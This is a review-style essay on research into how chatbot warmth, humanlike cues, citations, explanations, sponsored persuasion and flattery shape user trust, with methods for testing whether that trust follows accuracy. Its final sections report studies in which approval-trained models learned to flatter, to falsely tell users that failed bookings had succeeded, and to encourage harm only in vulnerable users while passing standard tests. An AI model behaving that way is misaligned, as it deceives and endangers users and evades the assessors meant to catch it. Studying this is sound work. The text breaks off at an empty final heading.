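Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested the idea on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, chatted in their own language for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers independently varied the AI's design and its sociability. The humanlike design had a name, a human emoji, informal language and a varying delay before it replied. Sociability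 meant empathy, warmth and friendly follow-up questions.

When both were turned up, people found the chatbot more humanlike and sent it more messages, but they didn't trust it more. The researchers measured trust with a game for real rewards, in which each participant chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Participants entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. An equivalence test ruled out an effect larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is better evidence than just failing to find a significant difference. People also didn't find the humanlike version more competent or intelligent.

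In Brazil, humanlike design raised the trust people reported, while in Japan the version with a humanlike design but little sociability lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly call these country results exploratory. Each country had only about 100 people in each arm, and six outcomes, three humanlike versions and six countries make 108 comparisons, of which about five would look significant by chance. The results don't establish that Brazilians are easily swayed by humanlike design, but they are a reason for a company or regulator to test a product where people will use it.

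The overall result also has limits. Giving points to a chatbot in a game is quite different from trusting what it says about a lump, and nobody in the study had anything serious to ask. All four researchers did the work at Google, which makes its own chatbots. Still, an assessor who finds a human name and an emoji on her list shouldn't assume they produce trust.

Five minutes may be too short for warmth to matter. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled how relationship-seeking the model was with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. They multiplied the vector by a strength, λ, and added it to the activations. Positive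 values made the model more personal, with jokes, claims of feeling and signs of interest in the user, while negative values made it colder and more formal. Each participant got one of five values from −1 to +1, where 0 is the unaltered model.

In the first session, people found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, was 6 points higher with the warmer models and grew over the month. Reliance, measured by asking people whether they acted on the model's advice or wanted to discuss problems with it, was 2.7 points higher with the warmer models. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warmer model instead of a colder one, one more person came to want it more while liking it less.

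These effects are modest and mostly self-reported. The only behavioural measure of attachment was whether people spent extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study. Overall, 44% did, and the share did not differ significantly between the warmer models as a group and the colder ones. People didn't find the warmer models more helpful, which fits the result from the six countries. Over a month, a warm manner seems to have made people fonder of the model and a little more reliant on it without making them think it was more useful.

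The main comparison is between warmer models and deliberately colder ones, which no company is likely to sell. But the design also shows the effect of different amounts of warmth (λ). Attachment peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and fell at 1, where the model seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28, where attachment was still rising. A product team that found a very gushing version unpopular could easily conclude that warmth is harmless, even though a moderate version would have had the most effect on attachment.

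The experiment also revealed an unplanned false cue. Some participants had a model with access to their earlier conversations and others didn't, but this access had little effect on most outcomes. Yet among people whose model remembered nothing, those with a warmer version rated it 13 points more personalised to them. An assessor who tested only the memory feature would have missed this.

### Do companions help lonely people?

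A cue that keeps people talking may benefit them. De Freitas and colleagues say that their earlier research showed AI companions relieving loneliness, mainly because users felt heard. In one part of that research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that after a month the warmer models had made no discernible difference to emotional health or to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection.

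These findings are compatible. Kirk and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot, so their comparison would miss any relief from loneliness that both kinds provide equally. In a separate study, they had a group use the model only once. People who discussed emotional matters with it every weekday ended the month with no better emotional health than that group, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies. Warmer models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the month.

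Companions probably give some people real relief, at least for a while, but making them more relationship-seeking probably increases attachment without increasing the relief. A company that defends a companion's warmth by saying it helps lonely people should be able to show that the warmth itself helps. Testing this requires following three groups for longer than a week: one with the companion as sold, one with a plainer version and one with no companion. The study should measure loneliness as well as time in the app, since people may spend more time there either because the companion is helping or because they can't stop using it.

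### Sponsored recommendations

Shopping gives an assessor a clearer outcome, because people either choose the product or don't. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of advertising inside chatbot replies, gave chatbots hidden instructions to mention a product "subtly and smoothly" and recorded whether users noticed.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to keep from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score in the table is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed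 no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

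Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People picked one 22% of the time with the search page and 61% with the persuasive chatbot, but those two versions differ in more than one way. The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first is a better control. People using it picked sponsored books about as often as people using the search page, so the chat format alone had little effect. The instruction to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points over that control. The five models did not differ significantly.

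Only 22% of people with the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 15% of those whose chatbot was hiding it did. Those who noticed could usually say which books the chatbot was promoting.

Salvi and colleagues also checked whether people wanted the book they had chosen by offering them a dollar in its place. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The rest still wanted it, which could mean that the chatbot had found them a decent book or that they did not care much about a dollar. A poorly chosen book wastes only an evening or two, so the same numbers may not hold for a more consequential choice, such as a pension.

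Newer evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Straight to the Product* (2026) tracked what shoppers did after an AI assistant answered a question by naming a particular product. In 2.07% of cases the shopper visited that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in an earlier week. Shoppers had named only 8% of these products earlier in the conversation, and excluding those barely changed the result. But the recommendations weren't randomly assigned, and someone who asks about kettles is presumably about to look at kettles anyway. The study shows that shoppers sometimes visit the pages of products the assistant names, but not how many would otherwise have bought something else, or nothing.

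### Does noticing protect people?

Spotting a chatbot's tactic is only useful if it helps people resist it. Companies sometimes defend a design by saying that users can see what it is doing, but interviews by Shi and colleagues showed that people spot some tactics and miss others.

Conversation can make a manipulative tactic harder to spot. In *GUI vs CUI*, a thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, Balliu (2026) showed 22 people mock-ups of the same dark patterns on web pages and in chats. When a shop demanded personal data it didn't need, 74% of responses to the web page identified the problem, compared with 25% of responses to the chat. Several participants praised the chat's questions as helpful. The sample is tiny, and the result doesn't hold for every pattern. People judged obstruction and sneaking more harshly in chat, because a chatbot that dodges a request to cancel comes across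 as rude. Balliu also cites an experiment by Adam and Benlian in which a chatbot-style form raised the share of people who gave their email address from 4% to 32%.

Recognising a dark pattern doesn't seem to help much either. Balliu describes a survey of 406 people by Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues, in which even those who detected a dark pattern said it had influenced them. These are self-reports, and comparing what people do when they notice with what they do when they don't would be better. But researchers can't assign noticing at random. People who notice may be more sceptical to begin with, or the chatbot may have pushed them harder.

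A researcher can assign a warning at random, as Salvi and colleagues did. Participants who knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and who saw labels on those books, still chose a sponsored one 55.5% of the time. This was 5.7 percentage points less than without the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly seven points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. Even with a 12-point reduction, people would still choose sponsored books far more often than they did with the neutral chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, an assessor needs about 1,100 people in each group.

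Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they varied who participants thought had written a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told that a person had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, yet its flattery shifted their view of the quarrel just as much. Knowing that you are talking to a machine isn't the same as recognising flattery, but the result suggests that people can score lower on a trust questionnaire and still be influenced as much.

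De Freitas and colleagues found that people rated all five of Jessie's tactics, including the curiosity hook, as more manipulative than the control reply. But people wanted to punish the company only when the tactic was also unpleasant. Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants likewise tolerated mild pressure and left when it was aggressive. Recognizing manipulation seems to protect people mainly when it makes them angry, and a competent designer can avoid provoking that anger.

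Secrecy also hurt the company, because the chatbot that tried to hide its persuasion sold far fewer sponsored books than the one that didn't, 41% against 61%. The more noticeable version was more effective, so an assessor can't judge how much effect a tactic has by how well it is hidden. This is awkward for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. On that view, the labelled chatbot probably isn't manipulative, although it swayed nearly as many people as the unlabelled one.

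### Whether the added trust was deserved

Suppose a well-run experiment shows that adding citations to a health app raises the share of users who follow its advice from 60% to 80%. Whether this helps users depends on how often the app is right. If it is right 95% of the time, most of the additional followers are better off, and people were too suspicious of the app without the citations. If it is right half the time, the citations have led more people into bad decisions. The increase is 20 points in both cases because the experiment changes only the citations. A test of earned trust instead changes the app's accuracy and keeps the citations the same.

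The experiments on AI have the same gap. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 quarrels, and some of the people the model reassured may have deserved it. The imagined quarrels are better in this respect because Reddit users had at least reached a verdict on them. Salvi and colleagues come closest to closing the gap because they chose the sponsored books at random. Those books were no better on average than the rest, so their quality can't explain why people picked them so much more often. But a sponsored book may still have suited the reader who picked it. To judge whether people were right to believe a system, an assessor also needs to know how often the system was right, and whether people believed it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

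## Measuring whether trust follows accuracy

Two subtractions show whether people rely on a system more when it deserves it. The first compares two systems:

*gap across systems* = share of advice users follow from a reliable system − share they follow from an unreliable one

The second compares answers from the same system:

*gap within a system* = share of correct advice users follow − share of wrong advice they follow

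Each gap can range from −100 to +100 percentage points, and zero means that accuracy makes no difference to what people do. The first gap quantifies the test for earned trust, in which an assessor makes a product less accurate and changes nothing else. The second shows whether users can tell a good answer from a bad one as they read it. For both, the assessor should count only advice that differs from what the user would have done anyway, because a user who agrees with a chatbot isn't necessarily relying on it.

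The two gaps are connected. Suppose a system is right in a share *p* of its answers, and users follow a share *c* of the correct ones and a share *w* of the wrong ones. Overall they follow *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* of its advice. Now take two systems with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, and users who judge each answer on its merits and know nothing about either system. The gap across systems is then

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*c* − *w*)

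which is the difference in accuracy multiplied by the gap within a system. If one version of a product is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and users follow 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, they will follow the better version 14 points more often. A larger gap means that they have also learned something about the versions themselves, such as their track records. To measure that learning alone, the assessor has to compare how people respond when both versions are right, or when both are wrong.

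A gap of 100 points isn't always the right goal. Someone who knows nothing about tax may do best to follow an adviser that is right 60% of the time, if her own guesses would be worse. The degraded version in a test should therefore be bad enough that users would do better to ignore it.

### Why average trust ratings are no substitute

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people play a loan-approval game with two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 among people who got no explanations and 4.22 among those who could question the model. The sample is far too small to settle anything, but the bigger problem is that the average combines trust in both models. A score of 4.22 could mean 4.9 for the good model and 3.5 for the bad one, which would be well-calibrated trust. It could also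 mean 4.22 for both, in which case the explanations had made people trust the bad model more.

Separate ratings for each system would fix that, but they would still measure only attitudes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 61% of students changed their answer to match a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, students in that group gave an average of 2.5 out of 7. An auditor who saw only the questionnaire would have concluded that the students had stopped relying on the chatbot.

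### Four experiments with right and wrong advisers

That experiment was one of four. In each, participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two options and saying how sure they were. The researchers had picked hard questions, and students got about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions, one per conversation, with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record: it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

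The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. Both experiments ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. Experiment 3, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made the last step harder by ending with a question the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Half the groups got a one-line hint naming an answer instead of a conversation. Experiment 4 recruited adults online, with an average age of 37. Some of them had a human adviser, and all of them got feedback.

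| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Followed after four right | Followed after two right | Followed after four wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 34 |
| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% | 46 |
| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% | −10 |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% | 19 |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% | 3 |
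| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – | 35 |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – | 6 |

(All figures are for the fifth conversation or hint. The gap in Experiment 4 is between four right and two right.)

With feedback, the chatbot's track record mattered a great deal. Without it, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of people in Experiment 3, against 38% for the one that had always been right. That reversal is not statistically significant. With roughly 50 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 points in favor of the chatbot that had been wrong to about 10 points in favor of the one that had been right. Even 10 points is well below the 46-point gap with feedback.

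In the last step of Experiment 3, every adviser argued for a wrong answer, including the one with the perfect record, so the 67% who switched gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. They did well on the measure across systems, since their trust followed the chatbot's record. They were still misled, because even earned trust doesn't protect people when a reliable product stops being reliable.

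Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants in Experiments 1 and 2 would have switched answers by chance, because they had been unsure of their original answers. The switching rate for the chatbot with four exposed errors was still clearly higher.

Experiment 2 shows why the assessor has to hold correctness constant. In the first four conversations, students got no feedback, and when a chatbot disagreed with them, they followed the helpful one 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53%. That 30-point gap could come entirely from students judging each answer on its merits rather than learning which chatbot to trust, because the helpful chatbot always argued for the correct answer in those disagreements and the unhelpful one never did. In the fifth conversation, both were right about equally often, and the gap disappeared.

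Jones and colleagues also found that people mostly trusted the chatbots from the first conversation and lost trust only when feedback exposed mistakes. They had expected people to be wary at first and to trust a chatbot more once it proved reliable.

### Human advisers and flattery

Across all conversations in Experiment 4, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65%. A perfect record, rather than a mixed one, helped the chatbot much more than it helped the humans. One likely reason is that the human advisers were other participants, who often had to defend a position they didn't understand, so they could be right four times and still sound clueless. The chatbot's messages were also about four times as long. Nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those with the chatbot guessed correctly. The comparison therefore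 partly reflects how well each adviser argued, and it doesn't show whether people would prefer a chatbot to a doctor.

The researchers also had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with participants ending up in agreement. When the chatbot's opening message contained flattery, the odds of agreement were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and a chatbot may flatter people who already seem persuadable. Chatbots also don't need flattery to persuade people. GPT-5, the model in Experiment 4, flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very persuasive.

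Participants were bad at working out why an adviser was wrong. After four wrong answers with feedback, students in Experiment 1 rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and deliberate deception (5.9) about equally likely. So a shopper who learns that an assistant recommended a poor kettle may assume this was a mistake even if the seller paid for the recommendation.

The setting was artificial in ways that could push the results in either direction. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they may have argued less than they would about their own money. The questions were puzzles with two options, which give people few clues that an adviser can't answer reliably. But the instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong and told people to think critically, which is more than many products do. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and in Experiment 1 they lasted just over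 a minute on average, so the results may not hold for someone who has used the same assistant for a year. The groups without feedback included only students, mostly about 21 years old. The central finding, that trust doesn't follow the adviser's record when nobody reveals the answers, needs repeating with older people and with questions they care about.

### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

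Jones and colleagues' data also show how much more often people adopted the same system's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. They pooled the conversations where the chatbot disagreed with the participant and the truth of its claim was independent of its record. Participants adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, a gap of 10 percentage points. In the final conversations alone, the gap was 3 points.

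The gap grew with people's confidence in their first answer. In the researchers' model, it was about 1 point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. Nearly all of the increase came from people who were confident and right, and who therefore had some knowledge to help them resist. Confidence alone was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The gap was close to zero when people didn't know the answer, which is usually when they consult a chatbot.

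### Long answers and confident wording

The wording could still help users who can't judge the content, because a language model gives each possible answer a probability, and correct answers tend to get higher ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's confidence in the answers. The 301 participants read explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o gave for its answers to exam and trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

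To score the estimates, the researchers in effect paired every correct answer with every wrong one and measured how often the correct one had the higher confidence. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people's estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' prose therefore conveyed little of the information in their probabilities about which answers were wrong. This score is similar to the gap within a system, but it uses beliefs instead of actions.

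A second experiment varied wording and length. People believed an answer more when it began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure", and more when the explanation was long. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 when given only the answer and how sure the model was.

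Confident wording is more promising, because a company can tie it to the model's probabilities. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people were better at telling which answers were right. But their own choices on the exam questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people went along with the model in 82% of cases, although it was right only about half the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, less often than if they had kept the model's answer (39%).

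Those models are old now, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current commercial models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and somewhat underconfident on the easiest. A product that faithfully put its model's confidence into words would still mislead people most on the hard questions.

### Citations

A citation lets a user check an answer, but it may raise her trust even if she never checks it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people each could ask GPT-4 ten questions. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant search results as citations. Others got citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

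People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, and five citations did no better than one. The paper's abstract reports this but omits that people trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones, so some of them had noticed. When people checked a random citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address, their average trust in the answer was 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking seems to remove the trust gained from a random citation, although sceptical people may also be more likely to check. Participants checked the citations on fewer than one in ten of the answers that had them.

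A larger experiment found no such sensitivity. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans real answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. Adding links raised trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The two studies' results differ, perhaps because they used different kinds of bad citations. Readers can spot a link to an unrelated page from its address, but an invented link can look right until someone opens it. If that explains the difference, Li and Aral's result is more relevant to AI products, because models that make up sources tend to make up plausible ones.

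Li and Aral also tested an honest cue, colouring parts of an answer green where the model's confidence was high and orange where it was low. People trusted these answers less than plain ones, even when the colouring included green. A company that looked only at trust scores would therefore keep the broken links and remove the colouring.

Both studies asked people how much they trusted an answer but didn't test whether they acted on it, so neither gap can be calculated from either study. Li and Aral did find that people who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results, which at least suggests that links lead people to do some checking. To find out whether the checking helps, an assessor could take a set of answers she knows to be right or wrong, attach sources that do or don't support them, and record which answers people act on.

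### Explanations

Liao and Sundar reported that users tend to take an explanation as a sign of competence. One common kind of explanation deserves particular suspicion, in which researchers explain a complex model by building a simpler one that roughly imitates it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that this method contains a paradox. If the simple model matched the original completely, it would already show how the original works, and nobody would need an explanation. If it doesn't match, the explanation describes something other than what the system did. They add that the usual purpose of such explanations is to build users' trust. Trust deliberately built with an unfaithful explanation comes close to the definition of engineered trust.

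An explanation can be useful without being faithful, though, if it gives the user reasons that she can check for herself. Jones and colleagues' third experiment offers some evidence, because some people got arguments and others got only a hint. In the last step, where the advice was always wrong, 42% of people followed it after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Arguing for a wrong answer made it about two and a half times as persuasive. But the earlier steps, among people who got no feedback and whose adviser disagreed with them, look better for explanations:

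| Advice | Followed after a one-line hint | Followed after a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 81% |
| Wrong | 32% | 48% |
| Gap within the system | −7 points | 33 points |

The arguments increased reliance on wrong answers by 16 points and on right answers by 56, so they worked partly as persuasion and partly as real evidence. People already had firm views on these questions, and the chatbot sometimes abandoned a false position when someone pushed back. The gap between the two increases would therefore probably be smaller for users less able to push back.

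General explanations of how a system works seem to have little effect on trust. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's own account of how its AI search works and its limits, and on average it didn't change their trust. It did raise trust among people who had never used generative AI, who are also the least able to judge whether the account is fair.

### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

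The cues discussed so far don't affect accuracy, but warmth may reduce it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations, with instructions to make them warmer but keep the content the same. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They tested each model on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories before and after this training.

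The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. It grew to 11 points when the user also stated a mistaken belief, and to 11.9 when the user said she was sad. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. A company that ran only those tests before releasing a friendlier version would probably have missed the increase in errors.

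Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, which points to warmth as the cause. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this conclusion. They rebuilt the training set from the same source at about ten times the size. They also trained models on the original replies with no change of tone, a control the earlier study lacked. This lowered test scores as much as the warm training did, and sometimes more. On a test of common misconceptions, a small Llama model's score fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of training. On a test of honesty, its score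 fell from 50% to 34% with the original replies and to 42% with the warm ones. The researchers blame the mismatch between chatty training conversations and short factual tests.

But their own results suggest that warmth is partly responsible. On trivia, warm training did worse than plain training in two of their three models. When they used a smaller training set that matched the tests, most of the damage disappeared, but honesty did not fully recover. Always-warm training lowered the honesty score in all three models, and in the small Llama it fell from 50% to 27%. Each model was more honest when trained to be warm only where the task called for it than when trained to be warm always.

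The two teams' controls probably gave different results in part because their models differ. At least two of Shi, Mehreen and colleagues' models have only 8 billion parameters, a size at which Ibrahim and colleagues also found some general damage. The cold-style control used much larger models. It seems likely that careless retraining hurts small models whatever the tone, and that constant warmth does further harm, mainly to honesty. Running the plain control on the larger models would test this, but nobody has done so yet. Meanwhile, an assessor can check a friendlier version of a product by putting the same questions to the old and new versions, including questions from users who are upset and mistaken.

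Neither team tested people. In experiments on users, warmth has shown little sign of raising trust, so there is not yet good evidence that warmth makes a model less accurate while making people trust it more. The case against flattery is stronger because flattery does raise trust.

### When do users find out that advice was wrong?

A company might object that these are first impressions, and that people who use a product every day will learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues' results support this where feedback is quick and clear. A gap of 34 to 46 points appeared after just four rounds. Many real uses give similar feedback, such as when code crashes, a spreadsheet formula returns an error, or a cake fails to rise.

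For many other uses, people find out late or never whether the AI was right. Jones and colleagues point out that people who act on financial, dietary or career advice may wait a long time for the result. Someone who doesn't get a job after a chatbot rewrote her application can't tell whether the application was at fault. Most questions about history, politics or who was to blame in a quarrel are never settled. Medical advice is often hard to judge too, because most minor complaints clear up whatever the patient does, and she may credit the chatbot.

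People may also carry trust from one kind of use to another, such as from asking about recipes to asking about medicines. Jones and colleagues saw high trust in the first conversation, which would fit this explanation, though they didn't test it. Li and Aral found that people who often use generative AI trust its search results more than other people do. Experience may have reassured them, or people who trust it more may use it more often. Frequent use didn't significantly change how much links raised their trust.

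Even noticing a chatbot's errors may not be enough to make people trust it less. In the groups without feedback, people resisted many of the chatbot's false claims, but in the final conversation they followed it as readily as people whose chatbot had been right all along. They seem to have rejected the claims without drawing a conclusion about the chatbot's reliability.

For each main use of a product, an assessor can write down how a user would discover that an answer was wrong, and how soon. Years of satisfied use are some evidence of earned trust for recipes and code, where users soon discover mistakes, but very weak evidence for advice about quarrels, pensions and most symptoms. For those uses, the assessor will have to measure the gaps between trust and accuracy herself, using questions whose answers she already knows.

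## Establishing how the design came about

Suppose the measurements show that people trust a chatbot just as much when it is wrong as when it is right, and that flattery is the reason. Someone at the company may have written the flattery into the chatbot's instructions. Or perhaps nobody asked for it, and the model learned it in training because flattered users pressed the thumbs-up button. The transcripts could look identical, but the origin matters under Klenk's account of manipulation, which depends on why the company used a method, and under any law that requires intent. It also affects how to fix the problem, because deleting an instruction won't remove flattery learned in training.

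### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal may score correctness and another whether users like the answer. The developers decide how much weight to give each signal.

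Take an invented example in which users ask a chatbot about their business plans, and the plans have serious holes. A frank answer points out the holes. It helps 90% of users, but only 60% approve of it. A flattering answer helps 50%, and 75% approve. If approval is the only reward, the flattering answer earns 0.75 on average and the frank one 0.60, so the updates keep making flattery more common. When the model flatters in a share *q* of its answers,

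average approval = 0.60 + 0.15*q*

average help = 0.90 − 0.40*q*

A model that flatters half the time has 67.5% approval and helps 70% of users. As training pushes the flattery rate *q* towards 1, approval rises to 75% while the share of users it helps falls to 50%. The product looks better to the company, and an A/B test that counts thumbs-up would show the same improvement, because it measures what training maximised.

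A second reward signal can prevent this if it has enough weight. Suppose help gets a weight of *λ* and approval gets the rest. The frank answer then scores higher when

0.90*λ* + 0.60(1 − *λ*) > 0.50*λ* + 0.75(1 − *λ*)

which is true when *λ* is above 3/11, or about 27%. With a weight of 30% on help, training favours frankness. At 25% it favours flattery. A team could cross that line just by adding another signal based on what users like, without anyone mentioning flattery. (Real companies can't observe help directly, so they have to use an estimate of it, which may have errors of its own.)

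### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

The example treats all users alike, but a model can learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then retrained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and repeated the process.

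Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

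At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share to 2% of users and had the other 98% reward sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful acts in the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. The 2% had background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even without those hints.

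An assessor could easily miss this. After training with 2% of users vulnerable, the model scored no differently than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two vulnerable users on average, and none about 13% of the time. Williams and colleagues point out that anyone searching for such behaviour has to use the kinds of conversation the model trained on, which outsiders usually don't have.

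The safeguards they tried were unreliable too. When they mixed in ordinary safety training, the model did better on the standard tests but kept encouraging harm in the therapy conversations. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot. So a company's assurance that it filtered its training data is weak evidence that its model doesn't manipulate people.

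An assessor also can't rely on asking the model. When the researchers gave it a private scratchpad, the reasoning it wrote there nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues themselves call one of their four settings unrealistic. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that approval training can produce targeted manipulation that nobody intended, but not how often commercial training does so.

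### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One commercial case is well documented. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI started withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

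The longer explanation of 2 May closely fits the arithmetic of the business plans. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In OpenAI's launch review, tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI launched the new version because of the users' approval, despite the testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision.

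On this evidence, the flattery was a by-product of training, but OpenAI chose to release the update after a vague warning. If the company had kept the update for months because usage rose, the judgement would be much harsher, even with the same training history. All the evidence comes from OpenAI, which calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The company doesn't give the weights of the reward signals or the results of the A/B test, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

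OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. An assessor could ask to see the launch reviews since then and check whether any of them blocked a launch.

### Training a model to persuade

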